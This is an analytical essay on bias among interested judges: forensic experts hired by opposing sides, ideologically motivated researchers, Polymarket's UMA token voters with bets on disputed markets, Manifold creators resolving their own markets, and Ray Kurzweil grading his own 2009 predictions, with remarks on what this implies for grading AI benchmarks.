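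Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. On the three main cases, their PCL-R scores averaged about three points higher than those of experts who believed they were working for the defence. The PCL-R leaves a lot to judgment, such as whether a person is "superficially charming". The experts also used the Static-99R, which relies largely on facts like age and criminal record, and there the difference between the sides was statistically significant in only one of four cases. This is good evidence for the prediction that bias grows with discretion, because the same people with the same stake scored the same offenders on both instruments.

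The largest difference in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations, which is considerable after a 15-minute conversation, but the two sides' scores still overlap a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a lower score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 27% of the time. Knowing who hired an expert is therefore weak evidence of whether that expert's score is wrong.

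The experiment also had no neutral group, so it measured the difference between two groups of interested resolvers, not the bias of either. The data cannot show, for example, whether both sides moved equally far from the neutral score, by about 1.5 points each on the PCL-R, or whether only the prosecution's experts moved, by three points.

Most of the experts probably didn't think they were favouring anybody. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. When asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie told Pacific Standard. This looks more like motivated reasoning than deliberate falsehood, although anyone who had skewed their scores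 on purpose would have been unlikely to admit it.

Experts have some choice in how they present even a score that involves little judgment. The same Static-99R total can indicate higher or lower risk depending on which group of past offenders the expert compares it with. Chevalier, Boccaccini, Murrie and Varela surveyed 109 experts about how they report and interpret these scores. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises the result in its title. Because this was a survey, lawyers' choice of experts could again explain some of the pattern.

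### Researchers with prior opinions

An opinion can also act as a stake, because researchers may be reluctant to find evidence against their own politics. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams first had to reproduce an earlier study that had found no effect. They could then analyse the data as they liked, and no two teams arrived at the same set of numbers.

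Before the analysis, the researchers had also said whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used those answers to look for bias in 1,253 estimates from 71 teams. Each estimate measures how support changes as immigration increases, so a negative number suggests that immigration reduces support.

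The averages were close together, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The differences were clearer at the extremes. 11.9% of estimates from anti-immigration teams were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, size and experience, and gave each team equal weight, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. A gap of 0.085 is the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.

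The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the gap to five decisions about method. One, they explain in City Journal, was whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants at a particular moment or as the rate at which immigrants arrive. Other participants, who reviewed the methods without knowing whose they were, rated those of both opinionated camps lower than those of the moderates.

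Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl have since challenged the main finding in a comment, which *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* summarises. They object that the effect appears only after adjusting for discipline, which means comparing each team with others of a similar disciplinary make-up. Four teams had nobody in their category to be compared with, so they contributed nothing to the estimate of bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl defined the categories differently and brought these teams back in, the effect disappeared. Of the 84 versions of the analysis they ran, only the original and two close variants produced a significant effect.

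Borjas and Breznau have a reason to adjust for discipline, since academic training may influence both a researcher's politics and their choice of methods. But their result depends on a few disputable choices, the same weakness they were investigating in others' work, and the researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned. The study is therefore weak evidence that prior views changed the estimates.

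It is better evidence that the same data can produce many different answers, although the amount of disagreement also needs qualifying. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, notes that the data contained six measures of support, for policies ranging from pensions to housing. Teams that chose different measures were testing different hypotheses, so some of their answers could differ without any being wrong.

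Two experiments on peer review, which Borjas and Breznau also describe, provide stronger evidence that opinions affect judgment. In one, Abramowitz and colleagues gave psychologists a study of student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that some reported higher well-being among the activists than among other students, and others reported lower. Left-leaning psychologists gave higher ratings to the version that favoured the activists. In the other, Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. Reviewers rated the same design more highly when the conclusion had left-liberal implications. A sceptic or an enthusiast who reviews a benchmark result may similarly find the method more convincing when they like the score.

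### How closely AI tests resemble these cases

Marking a mathematical proof, like deciding whether a wound has healed, requires judgment. The marker must decide whether a gap in the argument is serious, and may know which company's model wrote the proof. Scoring a report against a rubric and ruling on an ambiguous forecasting question require similar judgment. The experiments give good reason to expect some bias in all of these cases, even from honest experts with a small stake.

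High agreement between markers would not rule out bias, because the direction of their disagreements matters as well as the number. Suppose a developer's staff and outside experts mark the same 200 proofs and agree on 78% of them, the median rate in the medical trials, which leaves 44 disagreements. If each group is more generous in 22 of those cases, the two scores are identical. If the developer's staff are more generous in 25 and the outside experts in 19, the staff's score is three percentage points higher.

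General leniency is also more harmful in AI testing than in medicine. A clinical trial compares two groups, so leniency towards both largely cancels out. A test of the claim that a model will solve 75% of a set of proofs has no control group. If neutral markers would fail 30 of 100 proofs and interested markers recorded 35% fewer failures, as the non-blinded assessors did for treated patients, the score would rise from 70% to about 80% and the claim would be judged correct. This example probably exaggerates the danger, because those assessors' leniency may partly come from differences such as seeing the patient in person.

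The resemblance is much weaker when a program checks the answers, because a developer and an outsider who mark the same answers will then get the same score. The medical reviews had no comparable outcomes, and the nearest case in the forensic experiment, the Static-99R, showed little bias. Testers instead have discretion before and after the marking, when they decide matters such as which harness to use and which run to report. The closest parallel to these decisions is the immigration study, in which analysts also chose their own methods, but its evidence of bias is disputed. Preregistration would limit such choices, but blinding the marker would not affect them.

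None of these experiments varied the size of the stake, so they can't show whether a larger stake causes more bias. A developer could measure part of the effect by copying Murrie's design. It would give all its markers the same anonymous proofs, tell a randomly chosen half that the company's own model wrote them, and tell the other half that a rival's model did.

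## Voting records from Polymarket's disputed markets

The forensic experts in Murrie's study each received $400 and a hint of more work, whereas people who vote on the answer to a Polymarket question can have thousands of dollars bet on it. Public blockchains record both the bets and the votes, so anyone who can work out which accounts belong to the same person can check whether voters vote for the answer they bet on. Barron's, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg published analyses of these records in 2026.

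### From a proposed answer to a vote

According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can post a bond, typically $750, to propose how a question on its international platform should resolve. For the next two hours, anyone else can challenge the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A challenge leads to a second proposal, and the question goes to a vote only if someone challenges that one too. This second round helps explain why about 0.2% of markets reach a vote, although traders challenge about 1.5% of proposed answers.

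The voters hold and deposit a digital token called UMA (Universal Market Access), which shares its name with the oracle. They debate the question for a day or two on Discord, a chat service, and then vote in two stages. According to UMA's *FAQs*, they have 24 hours to submit their votes in scrambled form and another 24 hours to reveal them. Each deposited token carries one vote. Besides Yes or No, voters can decide that someone proposed the answer too early.

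An answer wins if the holders of 65% of all deposited tokens choose it and at least 5 million tokens are used to vote. If a vote misses either threshold, it moves to the next round, and UMA's *DVM 2.0* allows voters to delete a question after four such failures. Everyone who chose a losing answer or didn't vote loses 0.1% of their deposit, which UMA distributes among those who chose the winning answer.

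The two stages are supposed to stop voters from copying each other, but voters can still announce their choices on Discord. Devor (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an article for Barron's, that trading also continues during the vote. Polymarket can publish "additional context" about how to read the rules. These notes are not allowed to change the fundamental intent of the question, and voters are expected to consider them. Polymarket cannot overrule the vote, although it once refunded traders because it thought the voters were wrong.

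UMA is replacing the software that connects it to Polymarket. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the new version in July, says it gives administrators more control over the size of bonds, who may propose answers and who finalises undisputed ones. Token holders still vote on disputes, and the new controls do not restrict what they may bet on. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), an article on the Wall Street Journal's analysis, reports that the existing system does not restrict their bets either.

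Kalshi rules on all of its own markets. A spokesperson told Barron's that the company tries to avoid disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible scenario, but some still cause trouble. *Mantic Monday* describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. Kalshi used the first figure in the New York Times and kept to it when the newspaper published a higher one the next day. This system makes an identifiable company responsible for each ruling, but it also gives that company all the power. There are no individual votes for outsiders to match to bets.

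Polymarket adopted UMA to handle disputes in 2022, the year it settled a case with the US regulator of futures markets. Outsourcing disputes strengthened its argument that it was a decentralised offshore platform beyond the regulator's reach (Chepkova, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, 2026). Polymarket has since begun campaigning to win over American customers (AP, *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust*, 2026). Its separate US platform does not use UMA.

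### What a false vote costs

UMA's penalties are too small to strongly discourage voting against a verifiable outcome, though Polymarket told Barron's that they create "strong financial disincentives" to do so, whatever bets a voter holds. In July 2025, the ten largest voters held roughly 6.5 million tokens, about 30% of the average number voting, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. That implies an average of about 22 million. If the number was similar in May 2026, when a token cost 51 cents, a voter with a tenth of the tokens would have had a deposit of $1.1 million and would have lost $1,100 for a losing vote.

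Suppose this voter also has a bet that will pay $50,000 if the false answer wins. Counting only the penalty, a false vote is profitable if it raises that answer's chance of winning by more than 2.2 percentage points (1,100/50,000). The actual threshold is lower because the voter pays no penalty if the false answer wins.

UMA acknowledges that its penalties are small and says the real protection is the value of the token. Voters cannot withdraw their deposits for a week, and UMA expects the token's price to collapse if they corrupt a result. This could strongly deter large holders. A 5% fall would cost the voter in the example $55,000, more than the bet would pay. But the price will fall only if people conclude that the ruling was corrupt, and they may not when the question is ambiguous.

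### What the newspapers found

Barron's randomly sampled 50 Polymarket questions that UMA voters had resolved over a recent four-month period. It used an AI coding tool to search public blockchain data for voters with active bets on the questions they were deciding. It found such voters in 36 of the 50 markets, and in every case their vote matched their bet.

Looking at a full year, The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that roughly one dispute in five had at least one voter with a direct financial stake in the outcome. The 60% counts voters who had an account on the site, whether or not they had bet on the question they were judging. ReadOn's *Strange Judges* (2026) reports that more than 300 disputes had a voter with a stake. Market Briefs counts close to 2,000 disputed contracts over the year, which would make the share at least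 15%, reasonably close to one in five.

Barron's figure of 36 out of 50 is 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 83%, so chance cannot explain such a large difference between the two analyses. They covered different periods, and bettors may have become more common among voters as Polymarket grew. They may also have defined a stake differently, since including bets of a few dollars will produce a much higher count of conflicts than leaving them out.

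The number of conflicts found probably also depends on how an analyst matches accounts. People can vote from one crypto wallet and bet from another, so the analyst has to infer from transfers or other traces that both belong to the same person. A looser rule for linking wallets catches more conflicts but also links more strangers by mistake.

Both newspapers also counted disputes with at least one conflicted voter. The share of such disputes can be high even if very few voters have a bet. Suppose each dispute has 100 voters, and each has the same independent chance of holding a bet that the analyst can detect. A 1.3% chance would produce at least one conflict in 72% of disputes, and a 0.22% chance would produce one in 20%. So either newspaper's figure could be correct even if about 99% of voters had no bet on the question. The voters with bets could still hold a large share of the voting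 power, because some voters have far more tokens than others.

Bloomberg examined more than 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years and found that nine wallets accounted for half of all votes, according to BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of decentralised prediction markets, put the top five wallets' share at 45.6% and the top 13's at more than 65%, which is enough to settle a vote without anyone else.

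The nine wallets always voted together and always won, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, which quotes Bloomberg. Neither fact is strong evidence of a conspiracy. If the nine control half the votes and agree, they cannot lose, because a winning answer needs 65% of the deposited tokens and everyone else together has at most half. Honest voters would also agree whenever the answer is clear, and UMA penalises those who don't. Bloomberg's result shows that a few people have great power over the rulings, but not that they have bets on them.

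### Why votes match bets

Barron's perfect match may mean that voters rule for whichever side will pay them, or that they bet and vote based on the same opinion. Someone who reads the rules carefully and concludes that the answer is No may buy No and then vote No, and would have voted the same way without a bet.

Trading during the vote adds two more ways for bets and votes to match. Voters can choose an answer first and then bet on it. A large holder who does this profits from private knowledge of how they will vote, which is unfair to other traders even if the ruling is correct. Voters can also sell bets they no longer agree with. A trader who bought Yes but comes to believe that No is correct will probably sell the Yes contracts before voting No. An analyst who looks only at active bets will then find no conflict, and the remaining bets will almost always match the votes.

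How strongly the 36 matches suggest bias therefore depends on how often honest voters would vote against their own active bets. If honest voters' votes matched their bets 95% of the time, there would be a 16% chance of 36 matches in a row (0.95³⁶), while voters who always followed their bets would produce that run every time. The run would be about six times as likely if all the voters were biased as if all were honest. If the honest rate were 99%, the run would be only 1.4 times as likely, which is hardly any evidence of bias. Nobody knows the true rate, but the ease of selling a bet suggests that it is high.

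An earlier analysis by DL News has the same difficulty. It found that prominent members of the chat groups often won on disputed markets and rarely lost, but people who are good at reading the rules would also have a winning record. Two bettors accused of coordinating denied it.

A better test would use bets made before anyone knew what the dispute would be about. A trader who buys Yes in early March cannot foresee an argument in April about what counts as confirmation, so that choice should have little to do with how the trader honestly reads the disputed rule. If early buyers of Yes later vote Yes more often than early buyers of No do, the bets are probably influencing their votes. The analyst would have to include people who sold before the vote. Barron's reported no such comparison.

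Measuring resolver bias requires neutral rulings. Voters without bets are an imperfect source of them, because they are paid to vote with the majority, and a few large token holders can determine what the majority is. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* tries language models as an alternative.

### Whether the bets changed any outcomes

Hart Lambur, who co-founded UMA, told Barron's that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". In principle, an analyst can easily check this by removing those votes and seeing whether the same answer still wins. The claim is also plausible if most conflicted voters have few tokens. But Lambur has an interest in the system's reputation, and his reply doesn't cover voters whose bets Barron's failed to detect. People with bets can also persuade others on Discord before the vote, and removing only their own votes would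 not remove that effect.

UMA.rocks, a startup whose members pool their tokens and let a committee vote for them, accounts for about 8% of votes in recent disputes, which gives a committee member more power than an ordinary small voter. It dismissed one committee member, known as "Scout", after allegations of market manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but acknowledged regularly voting on contracts he had bet on. He told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest" and "morons with no conflict of interest", because people without a bet spend five minutes at most on research. Even if he is right about the research, bettors could present what they find as evidence without being allowed to vote.

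Polymarket also replies that only 0.21% of its markets led to a UMA vote over twelve months. That answers the claim that most resolutions are in doubt, but disputed markets are much larger than average. Market Briefs puts the amount at stake in the year's disputes at roughly $5 billion, or about $2.5 million per contract. ReadOn reports nearly $64 billion of trading across all prediction markets in 2025, and $26.2 billion on Polymarket alone in the first quarter of 2026. If the $5 billion refers to trading volume, disputes probably affected at least 5% of the money traded. Disputes are also becoming more frequent. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that 230 contracts worth over $1 billion went to a vote in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

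Critics often compare the size of these markets with the value of the token that protects them. All UMA tokens were worth about $46 million in May 2026. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market where, a month later, traders were disputing whether an interim agreement with Iran met the contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. That market's trading volume was about 7.5 times the value of all UMA tokens.

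This comparison exaggerates the potential profit. If a contract changes hands ten times, all ten trades count towards the volume, but the contract pays out only once. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* instead uses open interest, the value of the contracts still outstanding when someone challenges the answer. It found that an attack could be profitable in only 24 of the 3,029 markets it examined, or 0.8%. Even open interest is a high estimate of the gain, because attackers profit only from the contracts they own.

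The total value of the tokens also exaggerates the cost of an attack. UMA says an attacker would need 65% of all tokens, which would cost $30 million at the May price, but its own rule requires only 65% of deposited tokens. If 22 million tokens are deposited, an attacker could buy about 14 million of them from existing voters for $7 million. An attacker who deposited new tokens instead would need about 41 million, worth $21 million, because new deposits also increase the total. Buying this many tokens would raise the price, and so the real cost, but a group that already owns half the votes would need to buy far fewer.

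### Four disputed questions

The first dispute, over a phone call, involved documented conflicts of interest. In March 2026, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether he had spoken to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, about the war in Iran, and he replied, "I have." About $12 million of contracts depended on whether the two men would talk that month. Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation. On 29 March, the market-implied probability of Yes rose as high as 96.5%, apparently because someone with roughly 10% of the votes had announced a Yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then published a note that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the conversation had happened. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved No.

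Barron's found two voters who had bet on No and voted No. They had a conflict of interest, but they also followed Polymarket's reading, as did many others. Nothing suggests that their bets changed the result. Polymarket's note probably had much more influence than either voter.

A more troubling case is the market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. Traders had put about $7 million into it. According to *Mantic Monday*, voters had already decided that an apparent agreement in February did not count. In March, a group of Yes holders waited until Polymarket's employees were out of the office and then flooded the discussion with demands for a Yes ruling. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, saw that it was too late to change the result, and switched the recommendation to Yes. The final vote was 99% for Yes.

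The column considers the Ukraine mineral deal ruling the only real oracle failure among the disputes it describes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* also considers the ruling wrong, because no qualifying agreement existed. Jakobson, in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, blames a large token holder. Of the four disputes, this is the one where a stake most likely changed the final outcome. But these accounts do not link the decisive votes to particular bets, so they support the accusation without proving it. Some voters may instead have followed what looked like the winning side.

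In a far larger market, traders bet on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. Trading volume reached $242 million, more than 57% of it after the deadline, while UMA's tokens were worth $95 million in total. Zelensky had appeared in a jacket that many media organisations called a suit. UMA voters had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not one, and they eventually ruled No again. Traders accused large token holders of manipulating the vote to protect their bets. The Defiant reported no proof, and Lambur denied the accusation. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one, so neutral judges could easily have disagreed too.

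The fourth dispute was over whether a sale made before the deadline counted if it was confirmed afterward. Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May 2026 but disclosed the sale on 1 June. A market with more than $60 million in volume asked whether the company would sell any by 31 May. Polymarket published a note saying that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, and the voters settled on No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that one analyst accused large holders of using ambiguous rules to save their own positions, but it offers no evidence of such positions. In July, traders sued Polymarket over the ruling. That month, Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) covered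 a lawsuit alleging that the resolution process is open to manipulation.

In the Strategy and Trump–Xi markets, voters had a good reason to choose No whether or not they had bets, because Polymarket had told them how to read the rule. Polymarket's notes give voters an obvious answer to converge on, so the company may often decide the result even though it formally leaves the decision to others. The Ukraine case suggests that the notes are a safeguard only if a Polymarket employee acts in time.

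### Inside information and AI contracts

None of the four disputes concerned AI, but contracts on AI models create an additional conflict of interest. A developer's employees may know a model's score or release date weeks before the public does. ReadOn reports that OpenAI fired an employee for trading on internal information, but doesn't say what the trades were about. *Mantic Monday* describes a trader who got 22 of 23 Polymarket questions about Google's search rankings right and made $1 million. The column concludes that the trader must basically be a Google insider, but nobody has identified the person.

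Trading on early knowledge of the answer does not by itself bias a ruling and, according to the column, may even make the market's forecast more accurate. Resolution is at greater risk when the insider can also influence the answer. One Polymarket question asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and its rules relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The market resolved Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit unapproved and dismissed a member of staff.

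Many AI contracts depend on a single leaderboard. Someone who can edit it, or who decides which model to submit and when, could change a contract's outcome without owning any UMA tokens, and an analysis of voting records would not detect it. A bill before the US Congress would ban politicians and government staff from betting on government decisions, but it would not apply to AI company employees who bet on their own models.

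## Forecasters who judge their own bets and predictions

A Polymarket voter with a bet on a disputed question shares the decision with other token holders. On Manifold, one person can write a question, bet on it and decide the answer alone. Forecasters who grade their own published predictions are in a similar position, with their reputations at stake instead of play money. In theory, bias should be greatest in cases like these, where a sole judge applies vague criteria.

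### Manifold: the creator decides

Anyone can open a market on Manifold, and whoever opens it normally resolves it. James, one of the three founders, contrasted this with older prediction markets, which concentrated on objective criteria. Manifold leaves creators "free to use their judgment", so that people can ask questions no outsider could settle, such as whether the creator will enjoy something. The site also suggests betting Yes on a personal goal as motivation, in which case the bettor reports whether they met the goal.

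In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied almost 17,000 Manifold markets that had resolved Yes or No and found that their creators had traded in about 60% of them.

How a prediction market resolves can depend more on how its creator interprets the question than on what happened. In a 2022 market, traders bet on how much of Petrov Day, an annual commemoration on the forum LessWrong, would pass before someone used a red button to take down the forum's front page. A bug let an unauthorised user press the button within hours, and the page went down. The organiser decided that this didn't count and kept the market open. Traders who had bet on an early time were right about when the page would go down but had not predicted the organiser's decision.

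At first Manifold didn't enforce resolutions, and advised people to avoid markets whose creators they didn't trust. Moderators can now overturn a ruling, but only in exceptional circumstances. Manifold tells them to correct a blatant error, one that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria. If the ruling is defensible, "even if poorly", they may comment on it but not change it. When a creator profits substantially from an ambiguous ruling, moderators give a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. For fraud or a repeat offence, they correct the answer if there is a correct one, cancel the market if the question is ambiguous, and report the creator for a possible fine or ban.

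These rules are weakest when the question is ambiguous. Suppose a creator has paid 400 mana, Manifold's play money, for 1,000 Yes shares, each of which pays one mana if the market resolves Yes. A neutral reader of the ambiguous wording would lean towards No. Ruling No costs the creator the 400 mana, while ruling Yes earns a profit of 600 mana if the ruling stands. If moderators cancel the market instead, everyone gets their mana back, which still leaves the creator 400 mana better off than ruling No would have. The creator is worse off for trying only if it leads to a fine, a ban or a damaged reputation.

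Market creators are less tempted to rule in their own favor because nobody can exchange mana for cash. Traders can also review a creator's past rulings, and a creator with a bad reputation will attract fewer traders. Manifold's *Mod Powers* lists a ban that stops a user from creating or resolving markets.

Some rules are meant to prevent the problem earlier. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* tells creators not to exploit loopholes in their own markets and to clarify criteria that turn out to be vague. If only the creator or close friends can know the answer, moderators may exclude the market from the site's competitive leagues. The creator can avoid this by not trading, not giving friends an inside advantage, and promising at the start to provide concrete evidence.

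Creators can also ask someone else to judge. Some have done this informally, and Manifold's staff have discussed building it into the site. When a creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators can decide, but only if they all agree. Otherwise they cancel the market.

Traders can't tell from a conflict of interest which way a prediction market's creator will lean. In an argument over a market about a lawsuit, a critic complained that creators who bet in their own markets predictably resolve them unfairly. The creator, who held Yes shares, replied that they had clarified the criteria several times, each time making Yes less likely.

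### Metaculus: staff decide

Metaculus is a forecasting site where people submit probabilities and earn points, and sometimes prizes, for accuracy. Any user can propose a question, but Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* forbid the question's writer from keeping the power to resolve it. People can resolve their own private questions, which don't affect their public scores, and administrators resolve all the others.

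Volunteer moderators review each Metaculus question before publication, and under the site's guidelines, the resolution criteria should leave little discretion. One test is whether someone who could see the future could say definitively that the criteria had been met. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails, because people could argue about what counts as a goal and where it came from. Metaculus also normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Questions about AI capabilities will therefore often depend on a number that someone else has produced.

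If nobody can establish what happened, administrators resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, they annul it. Nobody receives a score in either case. On Manifold, creators can't cancel their own markets; only moderators and staff can. A creator can resolve an unclear question to a percentage, but that still divides the money according to the creator's judgment.

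Administrators can also change a resolution if they later find it was wrong given the information available at the time. They require stronger evidence from people who complain about unclear criteria only after a question has closed. This discourages forecasters from claiming that the criteria were ambiguous once they know they have lost.

Taking the decision away from the author removes the author's stake, but the platform can still have one. Metaculus publishes its accuracy record, which leaves out annulled questions. For questions that resolved in 2021, the crowd's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.108. This is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25. If 99 questions averaged 0.108 and the crowd gave 95% to the wrong answer on one more, scoring that question would worsen the average to 0.116, while annulling it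 would leave the average unchanged. Nothing suggests that Metaculus annuls questions for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it did.

A few very important questions go to a Resolution Council of one or more people named in advance. The council can have expertise that staff lack, but on AI questions the experts often have a stake in the result.

### Looking for bias in Manifold's trading records

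Neither Manifold nor Metaculus appears to publish a count of wrong or reversed resolutions, so there is no error rate to compare. Chen and colleagues found that Manifold cancelled 4.6% of markets on outside events and 5.0% of those about the creator's own life, but cancellation rates are a poor substitute for error rates. A market may be cancelled simply because its question was badly written, and the figures don't include false rulings that nobody corrected.

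As an indirect check, they compared how often creators' and strangers' purchases in the same market won. If creators regularly ruled for their own bets, their purchases should win more often. On outside events, such as elections and technology releases, creators' purchases won 0.9 percentage points less often than strangers', with a standard error of 1.0 (95% confidence interval about −2.9 to 1.1 points).

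A rough calculation shows how much bias would be consistent with this result. Suppose a creator has bought only Yes, strangers have bought equal amounts of Yes and No, and the creator falsely rules Yes when the correct answer is No. The false ruling raises the creator's success rate in that market from zero to 100%, while the strangers' rate stays at 50%. The creator's advantage over them therefore rises by 100 points, from −50 to 50. If this happened in one market in 100, creators' average advantage would rise by one point. So if honest creators would have done as well as strangers, false rulings probably affected no more than about 1% of these markets.

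Most questions have obvious answers. If only one market in 20 is ambiguous, false rulings in 1% of all markets could amount to a fifth of the ambiguous ones. The rate could also be higher than 1%, because creators may be worse traders than strangers. Purchases creators made more than a day before the market closed won 3.0 percentage points less often than strangers' did. If honest creators would have won three points less often overall, the data would be consistent with false rulings in about 4% of markets.

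On questions about their own lives, creators' purchases won 4.0 points more often than strangers', with a standard error of 1.2. That could reflect biased rulings, but creators also know things like whether they have been going to the gym, and can decide to go because they have bet on it. Their advantage came mostly from purchases in the last day. It disappeared when Chen and colleagues accounted for the price, because other traders had worked out much of the answer by that day.

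A better clue is whether a creator's bet predicts the ruling after accounting for the market price. For these personal questions, the estimated effect of holding Yes was small and not statistically significant. At a price of 50%, it would raise the chance of a Yes ruling to about 54%, with an interval from 49% to 60%. But other traders can see what the creator holds, and if they expect a biased ruling, they will push up the price beforehand. The bet will then appear to predict nothing beyond the price, even if the ruling is biased.

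Markets on outside events, by creators who never asked about their own lives, resolved Yes only 0.9 percentage points less often than their final prices implied. This doesn't prove that the rulings were fair, because prices can also be accurate when traders correctly predict an unfair ruling.

Creators also reported failure more often than traders expected. Markets about their creators' own futures resolved Yes 45.0% of the time, while their final prices averaged 49.4%. This is mild evidence against widespread false claims of success, which should have raised the share of markets that resolved Yes. It isn't stronger because traders may have been overoptimistic enough to hide the effect of false claims.

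Chen and colleagues were studying how well crowds predict individuals, not whether resolvers are biased, and they leave disputes and moderators' corrections for later research. A direct test of bias would give neutral judges the criteria and evidence from a random sample of closed markets, without showing them the creator's bets or ruling. The sample should include cancelled markets, because creators may ask for a cancellation when they are about to lose.

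### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Published predictions leave the forecaster even more discretion, because they seldom come with resolution criteria. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2010) assessed the predictions for 2009 that he had made in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Of the 147 he counted, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, which gave him a success rate of 86%.

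Kurzweil had a financial stake in that number as well as a reputation to protect. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* notes that his enterprises relied on the credibility of his vision. One was Singularity University, which he had co-founded and which charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course. The article also reproduces another of his counts from the same book, with 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total. He had changed what he counted as a separate prediction.

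*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) describes an outside assessment organised by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. He divided the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future. By his account, 18 people volunteered and nine took part. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they wished on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. One volunteer rated all 172. A separate group did the same kind of assessment through the website Youtopia.

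| Assessor | Correct | Partly correct or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |

For the volunteers, "correct" includes "weakly true" and "wrong" includes "weakly false". Their figures are shares of all their ratings, so a statement that several volunteers rated counts several times. Giving each of the nine volunteers equal weight made little difference.

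The two assessments covered predictions from the same book for the same year but used different lists. Armstrong's list had 25 more items than Kurzweil's, which could have lowered the score if Armstrong had mainly split failed predictions into separate items. But even if all 25 came from predictions that Kurzweil hadn't counted as correct, Kurzweil would still have 127 correct out of 172, or 74%. Splitting therefore can't explain the gap between the scores unless Armstrong's list also combined many of the successes.

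Deadlines explain some of the gap between Kurzweil's score for his own predictions and the volunteers' scores. Kurzweil argued that he had made predictions for whole decades, so one that was a few years late could be essentially correct. If the 12 predictions he rated "essentially correct" don't count as correct, his score falls to 78%, which is still far above the score either group of volunteers gave him.

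Most of the difference must come from how the judges interpreted the words or what they believed about the technology. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counted this as correct, citing phones carried in pockets and iPods worn as pins, among other examples. A stricter reader would say that a phone in a pocket is not embedded in clothing. He also defended his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards by counting music players and cameras as computers. But the full sentence, which he quotes in his defence, refers to devices that make phone calls and access the web, and most cameras in 2009 did neither.

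On other points Kurzweil had a good case. He had predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and a critic marked this false. Kurzweil replied that he had not said they would be common, and named companies and army units that already had them. A volunteer who had never heard of those products could easily make the same mistake as the critic. Kurzweil also objected that critics tended to pick out his failures. One had listed eight of his 147 predictions, three accurate and five false. Armstrong's assessment avoids that problem by covering the whole set.

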